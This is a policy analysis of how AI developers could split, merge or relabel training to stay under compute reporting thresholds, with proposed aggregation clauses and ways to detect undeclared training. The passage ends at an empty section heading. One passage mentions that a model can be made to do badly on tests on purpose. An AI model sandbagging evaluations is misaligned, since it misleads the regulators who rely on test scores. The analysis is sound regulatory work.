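*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining models using a known amount of compute. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains specialist models in mathematics, code and educational text. The table gives average scores over 24 tests.

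| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Plain average of the models' parameters | 39.6 |
| Joined experts that had not learned to work together | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained mixture of experts, same FLOP, half the data | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained mixture of experts, twice the FLOP, all the data | 51.5 |

At equal compute, FlexOlmo performed slightly better than the model whose experts trained together. Training the experts separately therefore did not hurt performance, and a count that left out some of them would have understated the compute used to train the model. Averaging the parameters instead produced a model that performed worse than the best specialist.

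On this evidence, Erben and colleagues apply their two rules the wrong way round. They add up unique compute for averaged models, where much of the specialist training is wasted, and ignore most of it for joined experts, where it can be as useful as ordinary training. Their analogy with models that run side by side is also weak, because Shi and colleagues attribute their result to the router's ability to use different experts for each token and in each layer, which separate models can't do.

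The models in the experiment were small, and most of the compute went into the shared base, which trained on a trillion tokens before each expert trained on 50 billion. In the largest version, with eight experts, the largest-member rule would have left out a quarter of the training tokens. The experiment doesn't show that ten models trained entirely apart would combine as well. The poor score of the experts that had not learned to work together suggests they would not, and a developer would probably have to train such a combination much further. That further training would count in any case.

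The unique sum is the safest default for both kinds of merging. It never exceeds the compute that went into the members, and developers gain nothing by dividing a model into experts. It will overstate the capability of some averaged models, but their developers can show the regulator poor test results, whereas a model that falls below the threshold is not tested.

### Models that stay separate

In an ensemble, several models answer the same request, and the developer averages their probabilities or picks the best answer. With routing, a classifier sends each request to the model that seems best suited. Neither method creates new parameters.

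Erben and colleagues therefore don't add up the members' compute. They argue that an ensemble can rarely do more than its members, so if no member has high-impact capabilities, the ensemble probably has none either. The scores in *FlexOlmo* mostly support this. An ensemble drawn from eight models averaged 47.6 over a wider set of tests, against 42.4 for its best member, but the gain came largely from each specialist covering the others' weak subjects. On code, the ensemble scored 24.0, modestly above the code specialist's 21.0.

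The Commission's rule on combined weights does not fit ensembles, and its annex on compute does not mention them. A developer could therefore avoid a merged total by training ten specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, keeping them separate behind a router, and selling them as one product. No single model would pass the EU threshold.

An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much compute to answer each request as a single model. Routing each request to one specialist avoids the extra compute but depends on choosing the right specialist. When Shi and colleagues had a language model choose, the average score was 40.0 or 40.8, depending on which language model they used. Using the mathematics specialist for every request scored higher.

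### Enlarging a trained model

In model expansion, the developer can derive the added parameters from the trained ones or start them from fresh values. Either way, part of the larger model is already trained, so it learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch.

The compute savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collect depend heavily on the model and method. One technique saved 22.5% for a version of GPT-2 grown from a model half its size, while another saved 76.4% for an image model. In a third experiment, the enlarged models needed about half the usual compute, and training the small starting model took only 1% of the total.

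An enlarged model has only one parent, so adding up the compute from each stretch of its training gives the unique sum. The largest-member rule gives the same total if the regulator adds the compute used after the enlargement.

A developer can still undercount if it trains only the new parts. Suppose it freezes the 4 × 10^11 parameters of the example model and adds 10^11 new ones. For each token, the new parameters take six operations each, or 6 × 10^11 in total, and the frozen ones take four each, or 1.6 × 10^12. Counting only the parameters that change would leave out nearly three quarters of the compute.

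Pistillo and Villalobos want to go further and lower the thresholds for enlarged models, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. If regulators assumed the largest savings, the thresholds would be 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. Lower thresholds would treat equally capable models more equally, but they would apply abruptly. A developer with a model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP could exceed the American threshold by adding one small layer and training it for a day, even though the model would be hardly any better. A minimum size for the expansion would prevent that, but developers could then enlarge their models in steps just below the minimum.

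## Rules that treat divided work as one

Two companies can each stay below a compute threshold by dividing the stages of training between them. Suppose Alder pre-trains the example model with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and passes the checkpoint to Birch, which does the reinforcement learning with 6.4 × 10^25. Each company has used less than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the finished model took 1.12 × 10^26. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether Birch must count Alder's run, so it is possible that neither company has to report anything.

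There are at least five ways to divide a count, and they call for different clauses.

| How the work is divided | Example | Clause that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| By time | Reinforcement learning starts a year after pre-training | Adding up by lineage |
| By legal entity | Alder and Birch belong to the same owner | Adding up across companies under common control |
| By contractor | Alder pays Birch to do the reinforcement learning | Adding up work done on another's behalf |
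| Through a teacher model | Alder trains a teacher, and Birch's student takes none of its parameters | A running total, or registration that names the teacher |
| By publishing data | Alder posts its synthetic text online before training on it | A look-back at the developer's own releases |

A test of purpose and a power to designate models individually can catch divisions that nobody thought of when drafting the law.

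### Adding up by lineage

A lineage clause could read:

> A model's training compute includes the compute used to train every earlier model whose parameters it started from or contains, no matter who trained it or when.

This gives Birch's model a total of 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission's rule on combining or reusing weights has much the same effect. Suppose Alder and Birch had each used a tenth as much compute, 4.8 × 10^24 and 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, both below the EU threshold. Birch has used more than a third of the original compute, so it becomes the provider of the modified model. Because Birch started from Alder's parameters, Alder's compute counts toward the model's total, which comes to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, and Birch has to notify the Commission.

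The clause settles the total but not who must report it. Alder's own model is still at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Alder may not know what Birch is doing with it. It makes sense to assign the duty to the company whose work takes the total over the threshold, which here is Birch. If the original model is already above the threshold, the law also needs a minimum for added compute, such as the Commission's one-third rule. Otherwise anyone who did even a little fine-tuning would have the duties of a frontier developer.

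Birch can only calculate this total if it knows Alder's figure. A second sentence could require Alder to give the running total to anyone it supplies with a checkpoint, or to the regulator if the figure is secret. The bigger weakness is that the clause only covers models that inherit parameters from earlier ones. If Alder trains a teacher and Birch trains a student on the teacher's outputs, starting from random parameters, the student has no earlier model in its lineage, so the clause misses the teacher's compute. Rewording the clause to cover every model that the new one learned from would also bring in the chatbots that wrote much of the text on the web, so it is better to cover the teacher in other clauses.

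### Companies that act together

A clause on related companies could read:

Persons count as one developer if they are under common control, if one trains a model on another's behalf, or if they train a model under an agreement to develop it together.

European law already covers work done by contractors. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model developed for it and puts it on the market is the provider. If Alder paid Birch to do the reinforcement learning and then released the model, Alder would be responsible for the full 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator and sometimes the consortium itself. The Commission decides this case by case.

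The Commission also deals with companies that divide their work across a border. Suppose Alder, outside the EU, supplies a model to Birch, which builds it into a product and sells that in the EU. Alder is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market, in which case Birch is. At least one of them therefore always has the provider's duties, and a law on divided training could copy that feature.

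Casper and colleagues define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership. This is meant to stop partners from staying under a threshold by passing an openly released checkpoint from one to the other, but it applies only if they have a contract. If Alder publishes its checkpoint and Birch downloads it a month later without a contract, they are two developers. The same proposal lets Birch leave out the compute behind open resources that it got for free from others. Birch would count 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Alder 4.8 × 10^25, and neither would report the model. A lineage clause without that exemption would require the model to be reported.

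Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards will also have to address crowdsourced and federated projects. In FlexOlmo, for example, each data owner trains its own expert, and no participant needs to control the others. The organisation that assembles the experts and releases the result is the obvious one to file the report.

#### What common ownership proves

A US bank must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, and it must add together transactions that it knows are by or for the same person. *Aggregation*, a federal regulation available online in the eCFR, counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution.

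The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, explains when banks must combine transactions by companies with the same owner in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). Banks presume that separately incorporated companies are independent unless the companies have the same staff and address, or one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses. In the bureau's example, two companies share an owner and an address and constantly mix their funds. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank must report a single deposit of $11,000.

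A presumption of independence makes sense for banks, since a person who owns a bakery and a garage usually runs them as two businesses. It makes less sense for companies that can afford 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At $7 million to $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, that much compute costs roughly $34 million to $48 million, and few subsidiaries spend that much without the owner's approval. A compute rule could therefore presume that companies with the same owner are one developer unless they show that they work separately. Evidence of joint work would include shared chips, staff or code, or one company paying for the other's compute.

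Treating a group as one developer should not merge the compute totals of its different models. If one subsidiary trains a weather model and another trains a language model, each model still has its own total. The clause matters for work such as generating private training text. Without it, a group could have a subsidiary generate the text and publish it as if it came from an unrelated party.

Under the banking rule, the duty to add up transactions depends on knowing about them, a weakness that a compute rule would share. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* describes a customer who handed cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. If Alder and Birch rent chips from different cloud companies, neither cloud company sees all of the training, and there may be no one who, like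 the money-transfer company, knows about both parts. A compute rule should therefore require the developers themselves to add up the compute.

### A test of purpose

Clauses about control and lineage describe particular arrangements, and a determined developer can look for one they don't describe. Lawmakers can add a general clause:

> If a person divides, delays or relabels work on a model, and a main purpose is to keep a total below a threshold, the work counts as if it were undivided.

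American law calls the equivalent in banking "structuring". Under *31 CFR 1010.100(xx)*, it covers cash transactions of any amount, alone or with others, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rules. The transactions don't have to exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any day. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the offence carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth over $100,000 in a year.

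FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, explains that the prohibition also applies to anyone who causes a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement. A compute law needs a similar rule. If Alder falsely told Birch that the checkpoint had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Birch would in good faith calculate a total of 9.4 × 10^25 and not report. The fault would be Alder's, even though Alder had no duty to report the model itself.

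It is hard to prove that a developer divided its training to avoid the threshold. Someone who deposits $9,900 in cash five days in a row has few innocent explanations, but a developer that stops pre-training at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and has another company continue has many. Its chips may have been needed elsewhere, or the other company may have been better at reinforcement learning. Without direct evidence of intent, such as an incriminating email, a regulator would struggle to show that the threshold influenced the decision.

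That makes a purpose test a poor main rule, though it may still deter large companies, where many employees would know about such a plan. The test would be easier to apply if developers had to record their reasons for dividing work when they divide it. A regulator could require this record whenever the divided jobs would together exceed the threshold, and treat a missing record as evidence of avoidance.

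Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is assumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence, so that aim doesn't have to be proved. A presumption this strong would be hard to defend in a national law with prison sentences, but a weaker one seems fair when the consequence is having to file a notification.

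### A running total with a look-back period

A lineage clause adds up the jobs behind one model. A running total instead adds up everything a developer has done within a set time, whether or not any parameters connect the jobs:

> A developer adds up the compute it has used over the past 24 months to train general-purpose models and to generate training data for them, including data it has published. If the sum exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the developer reports the jobs and any reasons to treat them as separate.

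Under this clause, a developer that posts synthetic text online would still count the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate it. The developer would also report a teacher model along with its student.

American tax law also adds up cash payments to businesses, but over 12 months rather than the single business day used for banks (GPO, 2014). A business totals the payments it receives for one transaction or several related ones, and reports within 15 days of the payment that takes the total over $10,000. It reports again each time that payments not yet reported pass $10,000. A developer could likewise report once for each further 10^26 FLOP, so it would not have to notify the regulator of every small job after the first report.

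Casper and colleagues suggest counting a developer's own open releases toward its next model for about six months, which is short for large projects. In the example, pre-training took about three months and the developer then waited four months before continuing. A company that published its base model and waited seven months before starting the next one could leave the base model out of the count.

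The longer the window, the less a developer gains by waiting it out. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, two years of progress cut the compute needed for an equally good model by a factor of about 6.3. A developer that waited two years before using the example model as a teacher could by then train an equally good model from scratch with about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 1.16 × 10^26 for the original, so it would have gained little by waiting.

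A running total counts too much compute. A developer that trained ten unrelated language models in two years, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for each, would have a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although each model is far below the Californian threshold. The draft wording therefore calls only for a report and lets the developer argue that the jobs are separate.

#### The group explosion

The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union, offers a way to decide such arguments. It covered nuclear explosions for engineering projects such as excavation, and limited any individual explosion to 150 kilotons. Without a further rule, a state could have set off several charges together and claimed that each was within the limit.

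The negotiators therefore defined a "group explosion" as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that can be connected by straight lines of at most 40 kilometres each. A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield, and the total may not exceed 1.5 megatons. For groups above 150 kilotons, the other side may set up a local network of seismic stations to count the individual explosions.

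Under this arrangement, a state that wants its explosions judged one by one has to enable the other side to tell them apart. The same principle would suit AI training. If a developer's running total passed 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would treat its training jobs as one run until the developer showed that they had different starting parameters, data and teacher models. A developer with ten unrelated models could show this from its own records in an afternoon, whereas one that had divided a single model into ten parts could not.

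The treaty's exact limits on time and distance would be harder to copy. Explosions six seconds apart do not count as a group, which probably matters little because instruments can tell them apart. Training has no comparable interval, since a checkpoint is as useful after a month as after a day. A lineage clause should therefore have no time limit, though a fixed window can work for a running total.

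### A lower threshold for registration

The clauses so far help only if someone knows that the pieces exist. A law can require developers to register large jobs well before they reach the main threshold:

> Anyone who plans to take a model's cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP registers the job beforehand and names the checkpoint it starts from, its teacher models and the sources of its synthetic data.

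Alder and Birch would both have to register, and Birch's entry would name Alder's checkpoint, so a regulator could add the two figures even if it suspected nothing. Dividing the work into smaller jobs wouldn't help the companies avoid the threshold, which applies to the cumulative total. If Birch split its reinforcement learning into ten parts, it would have to register all ten.

The 1976 treaty has such a lower tier. Its limit is 150 kilotons, but notification starts at 35. At least 180 days before placing the first explosive, the state must report the number of explosives, the planned yield of each and the purpose of the project.

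The extra work for regulators looks manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast a little over twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 at the end of 2028, so the lower threshold would roughly double the number of entries. Registration would cost developers little compared with the $7 million or more they would be spending on chips. But it depends on honest entries, so it needs monitoring and audits that can expose false ones.

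#### Training runs in draft treaties

A treaty that bans large training runs gives developers a stronger reason to divide them than a law that only requires reporting. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Before starting such a run, a state would have to report the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

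They define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions with different settings to see which works best. Including searches is stricter than the Commission's approach, which lets providers leave out experiments that only teach their staff something.

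The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The definition of post-training includes any training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect, so a developer could not claim the higher limit by calling further training of an old model a new pre-training run.

The 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons left a similar gap, because a state could have described a larger test as an engineering project. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American account from the time, the United States did not seek ratification of the 1974 treaty until the treaty on peaceful explosions had imposed the same limit, because the first treaty would have been incomplete without it.

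The MIRI draft does not add successive runs together in its definitions or in its article on training. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and follow that with ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Each run would be within its limit, but together they would use 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The wording would allow an inspector to treat all eleven runs as one "computational process". Inspectors must also approve each of these runs, so they could refuse the later ones.

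The draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP and relies on hardware limits instead. States must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities, and may not break up or reassign chips to avoid this. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, a series of smaller jobs on the same model would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about 73 days, without any of them needing approval. The draft could make this a clear violation with one sentence requiring all runs on the same parameters to be added together, although someone would still have to discover it.

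Other proposals are less clear about which compute counts toward the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development and proposes that states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes disagreement over whether to count only pre-training compute or also the compute used for post-training and for running the model. Annual meetings could adjust the threshold, but if a treaty doesn't define which compute counts, its parties could end up following different rules.

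### Power to designate a model

The last clause does without a compute count:

> The regulator may apply the duties for models above the threshold to any model with matching capabilities, whatever its training compute.

Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as one with systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. If Alder and Birch avoided every aggregation rule, the Commission could still designate the model they produced.

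Under Article 51(1)(a) of the Act, a model has systemic risk as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. A provider that divided the work and ended up with such a model would have the full duties without any decision by the Commission. But for now only a compute total or a large modification triggers a notification, so the Commission would not be notified of the model.

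Designation can also account for compute that no count of training includes. Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers can move work from training to inference, for example by letting a model make many attempts at each question. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. They recommend taking inference into account when calculating thresholds, but a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use per question. Designating models based on what they can do seems more practical.

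The weakness of designation is that it can take effect late. If the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, which may be months after release. If the provider instead passed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, its duties run from the day it passed, and the Commission can fine it. A developer that successfully divides its work therefore avoids these duties until the Commission designates the model. The provider can also ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. Designation suits the rare model that the threshold misses, but a regulator that relied on it for every divided run would always act late.

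### Triggers based on the developer

A rival approach would regulate a developer as a whole once its revenue or research spending passed a set amount. This would avoid the question of which jobs belong to one model. The rules would cover every model the developer trained, including students, branches and merged models, so splitting a run into smaller ones would not exempt it.

SB 53 already has a $500 million revenue condition, but it only narrows the law's scope. If Alder and Birch were both start-ups with few customers, most of the law would not apply to them even if their compute were added together.

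Revenue alone would be a weak trigger for the same reason. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Research spending follows the work more closely, but two companies can divide spending as easily as compute. At the prices used above, Alder spends about $34 million to $48 million on pre-training, and Birch spends about $45 million to $64 million on reinforcement learning. A trigger of $100 million in training costs would cover neither company. Their combined spending would be $78 million to $112 million, so even if the rule combined their spending, coverage would depend on the price of chips.

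A developer-wide trigger therefore still needs a clause on common control. Its advantage is that accountants, tax officials and courts regularly decide whether two companies are under common control, whereas few of them have ever had to decide whether two sets of parameters are one model.

Casper and colleagues would set separate thresholds for compute and spending. A developer can reduce one by increasing the other, since generating training text with a model takes more compute but less money than hiring people to write it. A spending threshold also helps where compute is unknown. If Birch buys answers from a competitor's model, it can't tell how many operations went into them, but an auditor can see from the invoice what Birch paid.

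Still, a regulator can learn little from spending about which model deserves attention. A large developer may release dozens of models a year, most of them harmless. It seems best to use a company-wide trigger to decide who has to keep records and register jobs, and then use each model's compute to decide which models to test first. The running total would also be unnecessary for large developers, because they would already be registering every job.

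### Objections to broad aggregation

These rules would burden companies, which would have to trace checkpoints and record where data came from. Some would do so only to find that they were far below a threshold. Exempting small modifications and starting registration at 10^25 FLOP would remove most of that burden. Developers above that level already keep detailed logs because they pay for the chips. The running total would be the most troublesome clause because it requires a company to list unrelated projects. A regulator that could get the same information through registration should omit it.

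Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because a developer has to know before it starts a run whether the run will cross the threshold, but whether Birch counts as Alder's partner may depend on facts that come out later. FinCEN admits that there are no universal rules for deciding when two companies are really one, and leaves the decision to the bank. It reduces the harm from this uncertainty by having the bank add up the companies' transactions "going forward" once it has decided to treat them as one. A compute regulator could likewise apply a new grouping only to later training, unless the developer had set out to avoid the threshold. It could also answer questions from companies like Alder and Birch before they sign a contract.

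Aggregation could also harm open models. If Alder published its checkpoint and then became responsible for everything others did with it, it would probably stop publishing. A lineage clause that puts the duty on whoever crosses the threshold avoids this, but it still gives Birch a reason to choose a model trained with less compute than Alder's. Birch plans 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training, so it stays below 10^26 only if it starts from a model trained with less than 3.6 × 10^25.

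In the EU, crossing the threshold adds more duties for the provider of an open model than for the provider of a closed one. The European Commission exempts providers of free and open-source models from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing a representative in the EU. Providers lose all these exemptions if their model has systemic risk. If adding Alder's compute takes Birch's model over the threshold, Birch takes on these duties as well as the safety duties.

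Leaving open models out of the count, as Casper and colleagues propose, would spare Birch this burden, but it would also let Alder and Birch divide a run by publishing the checkpoint. A notification and some tests are a modest burden for a company about to spend more than $45 million on training. The exemption makes more sense for the far larger number of people who adapt open models with a tiny fraction of the original compute, but a minimum size for modifications already protects them.

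## Detecting undeclared or divided training

According to Erben and colleagues, a developer can avoid its duties either by reporting a compute total that is too low or by not reporting a large run at all. Under the EU's AI Act, a low total is probably the bigger worry. The Act covers models on the European market, and a regulator can easily see that a model is on sale, but not whether it took 8 × 10^24 or 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Undeclared runs are a bigger problem for a treaty that bans large runs, because the developer may never release the model.

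Suppose Birch releases the model it built from Alder's checkpoint and reports only its own 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. A verifier then needs some sign that the report omits Alder's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Check | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Chip records, token counts and energy use | Most of the evidence comes from the developer |
| Cloud companies' records | Chip time and the customer's identity | Each company knows only its own customers |
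| Registers of large clusters | Size, location and owner of each site | They list who could have trained a model, not who did |
| Checkpoints and logs | Saved parameters, data and settings | The strongest versions need hardware that does not exist yet |
| Capability | Test scores | Too imprecise to find a missing half |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Someone has to come forward |

### Comparing estimates of the same work

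If a developer has reported both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, a regulator can compare them. Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold, or a conflict with other information from the developer, would be evidence of non-compliance. This check needs no new law, because providers already have to document their compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can demand the documents.

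The comparison catches work that a developer left out of one estimate but not the other. Suppose Birch discards nine of every ten rollouts and counts only the tokens it kept. Its architecture-based estimate is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 2.08 × 10^26, more than three times as many. Complete chip records would reveal the gap, although it is well below tenfold. Honest estimates usually differ by less than a factor of two, so a regulator would do better to start asking questions at a twofold gap.

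The comparison cannot detect work that is missing from both estimates. Birch never ran Alder's pre-training, so neither its chip records nor its token counts include that work. Both estimates come to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but they would agree whether or not there was an earlier stage.

A regulator can also make a third estimate from electricity use. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the example model's first pre-training run, with 12,000 chips for 87 days, would use at most about 17.5 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Cooling and other equipment might double that. If the site used 80 gigawatt-hours in those months, it was also running a lot of other work, and the regulator could ask what it was. The electricity bill is useful because another company issued it, but it covers the whole site, so it can only give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

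### Records from cloud companies

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which record customers' usage for billing and maintenance. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators use these records to judge the type and amount of work. A customer that rented tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the rental time gives an upper limit on the run's compute, since the customer may also have used the chips for experiments or to serve users.

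Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules. The record could include the customer's corporate structure, its ultimate owners and the purpose of the rental. President Biden's executive order on AI would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers that trained highly capable models, but the United States dropped that plan along with the order.

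The records are most useful for detecting divided work when a regulator can pool them. A regulator that has the records of both Alder's and Birch's cloud companies can add up the chip time of customers that share an owner. If Alder and Birch have different owners, it sees two customers that each used several times 10^25 FLOP. That is enough reason to ask Alder where its checkpoint went and Birch where its checkpoint came from, though it doesn't prove a connection.

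Cloud companies' records are less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation or have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues add that the AI Act doesn't clearly authorise the Commission to obtain cloud companies' data.

One option is for developers to voluntarily ask their cloud company to confirm their total compute. Honest developers near a threshold would gain because they could prove that they are below it. A developer that had left out some of its compute would not ask, but regulators could look first at developers that offer no confirmation.

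### Registers of large clusters

A regulator can also list every site with enough chips to train a model above the threshold. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Governments could require owners to register their clusters and chip sellers to report large sales, and could use satellite images and data on energy use to look for undeclared sites. Erben and colleagues would keep such surveillance as a last resort for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

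The revoked American order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in 29 days. The limit was far too high to find every run near a threshold, because the example model used only 12,000 chips for pre-training, about an eighth of the limit, and is assumed to have used 50,000 for reinforcement learning, half of the limit.

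A register should cover sites that could reach the threshold within the length of a normal run. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, and reaching 10^26 takes about 29,000. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. That is enough for at most about 5,400 clusters of the smaller size or 540 of the larger, so a register would be manageable at either threshold. However, many of these sites only serve customers and never train models.

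#### Accounting for every chip-hour

Two 2025 papers propose a way to use such a list. Under the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the owner shows that all large-scale compute went into permitted work, so the verifier doesn't have to search for a forbidden run. The paper favours tracking chips over electricity, which has too many other uses, and over data and algorithms, which take up too little space to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a register in which data-centre operators record the jobs they run.

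To rule out a large undeclared run, a site's owner has to account for enough chip time that the remainder is too small for one. A site with 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Its owner would have to account for 84% of the chip time to rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, and more than 98% to rule out one of 10^25.

That margin shrinks when a developer can spread a run over several sites or years. If ten such sites each leave 2% of a year's chip time unexplained, the total is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Checking each site separately would reveal nothing unusual, so verifiers have to add up the unexplained computation, just as an aggregation rule adds declared jobs.

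### Checkpoints and training logs

Logs and checkpoints are the most direct evidence that two pieces of work belong to the same training run. If Birch's first checkpoint is identical to Alder's last one, Birch continued Alder's run, regardless of their contracts.

Training logs can also show that part of a run is missing. At the start of training from scratch, a model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss is about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. If the first loss in Birch's log is around 2, the model had already learned a great deal and the log omits that earlier training.

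Birch could submit an altered log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a stronger check built on training transcripts, which contain the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters they were working on. An inspector would later pick some of the snapshots, and the developer would have to produce a valid transcript for each. A snapshot without a transcript would reveal an undeclared run.

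To test a transcript, the verifier can repeat part of the training. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next stretch and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Chips don't always round numbers in the same way, so the verifier has to allow small differences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this kind of partial re-run in a data centre that both sides trust. Repeating a random 1% of the example model's first pre-training run would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about three weeks on 500 H100s. Researchers call protocols "proof of training data" if they let a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of parameters.

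Under Shavit's proposal, training pauses while the chips save snapshots, each checkpoint may take up terabytes until the inspection, and the verifier needs chips of its own. He expects this overhead to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute. Transcripts also contain trade secrets, so the inspector would have to verify them without seeing the raw contents. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for comprehensive monitoring on chips was not yet available. Using it everywhere would also take a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

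A smaller step would be for chips to sign a record of the operations they perform, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests. Alder could hand over the signed record with its checkpoint, so Birch would not have to take Alder's word for the total.

Even a perfect set of transcripts would leave out some of the compute behind a model. If Birch's model learned from text that another model wrote, the transcript would record the text but not the compute used to write it. The verifier could then ask for a transcript or an invoice for the data.

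### Capability out of line with declared compute

A regulator can also compare a model's test scores with its declared compute. If the model scores far better than others with a similar total, some of its compute may be undeclared. Erben and colleagues recommend this comparison for finding outliers and for spot checks on models with declared totals well below the threshold. It needs no confidential information, since anyone with access to the model can run the tests.

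Birch's report would probably pass this check, because the full total is 1.75 times what Birch declared, while Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is better at finding much larger omissions, such as a model declared at 10^25 FLOP that used 10^26.

A high score can also come from better data, more efficient algorithms or distillation, all of which raise scores without much extra training compute. Flagging a distilled model would still be useful even if its declared total were correct, because it would lead the regulator to ask about the model it was distilled from. Developers can also deliberately make a model do badly on tests, so a low score doesn't rule out undeclared training. A regulator should therefore treat test scores as a reason to request records, not as proof of a false report.

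### Whistleblowers

Some of Birch's engineers would know that their checkpoint came from Alder, because they loaded it. A report from one of them could confirm this in a day, while the other checks can provide only suggestive evidence. Erben and colleagues want protected reporting channels for employees of both AI developers and cloud companies.

The AI Office now has a tool for such reports. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. It is less clear whether an engineer at a cloud company would qualify.

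The Office also runs a general complaints tool, but it is not anonymous and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about its provider. Their complaints could help here, because a company that modifies a model and needs the original's compute total may be the first to notice that the provider's figures are inconsistent.

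California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and gives those employees a right to sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But these protections do little good if no employee knows enough to report. If one team generates data and another trains models, each employee may know only part of the total compute. Requiring developers to keep a running total with each checkpoint would also help here, since more people would see the full figure.

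### Training across several data centres

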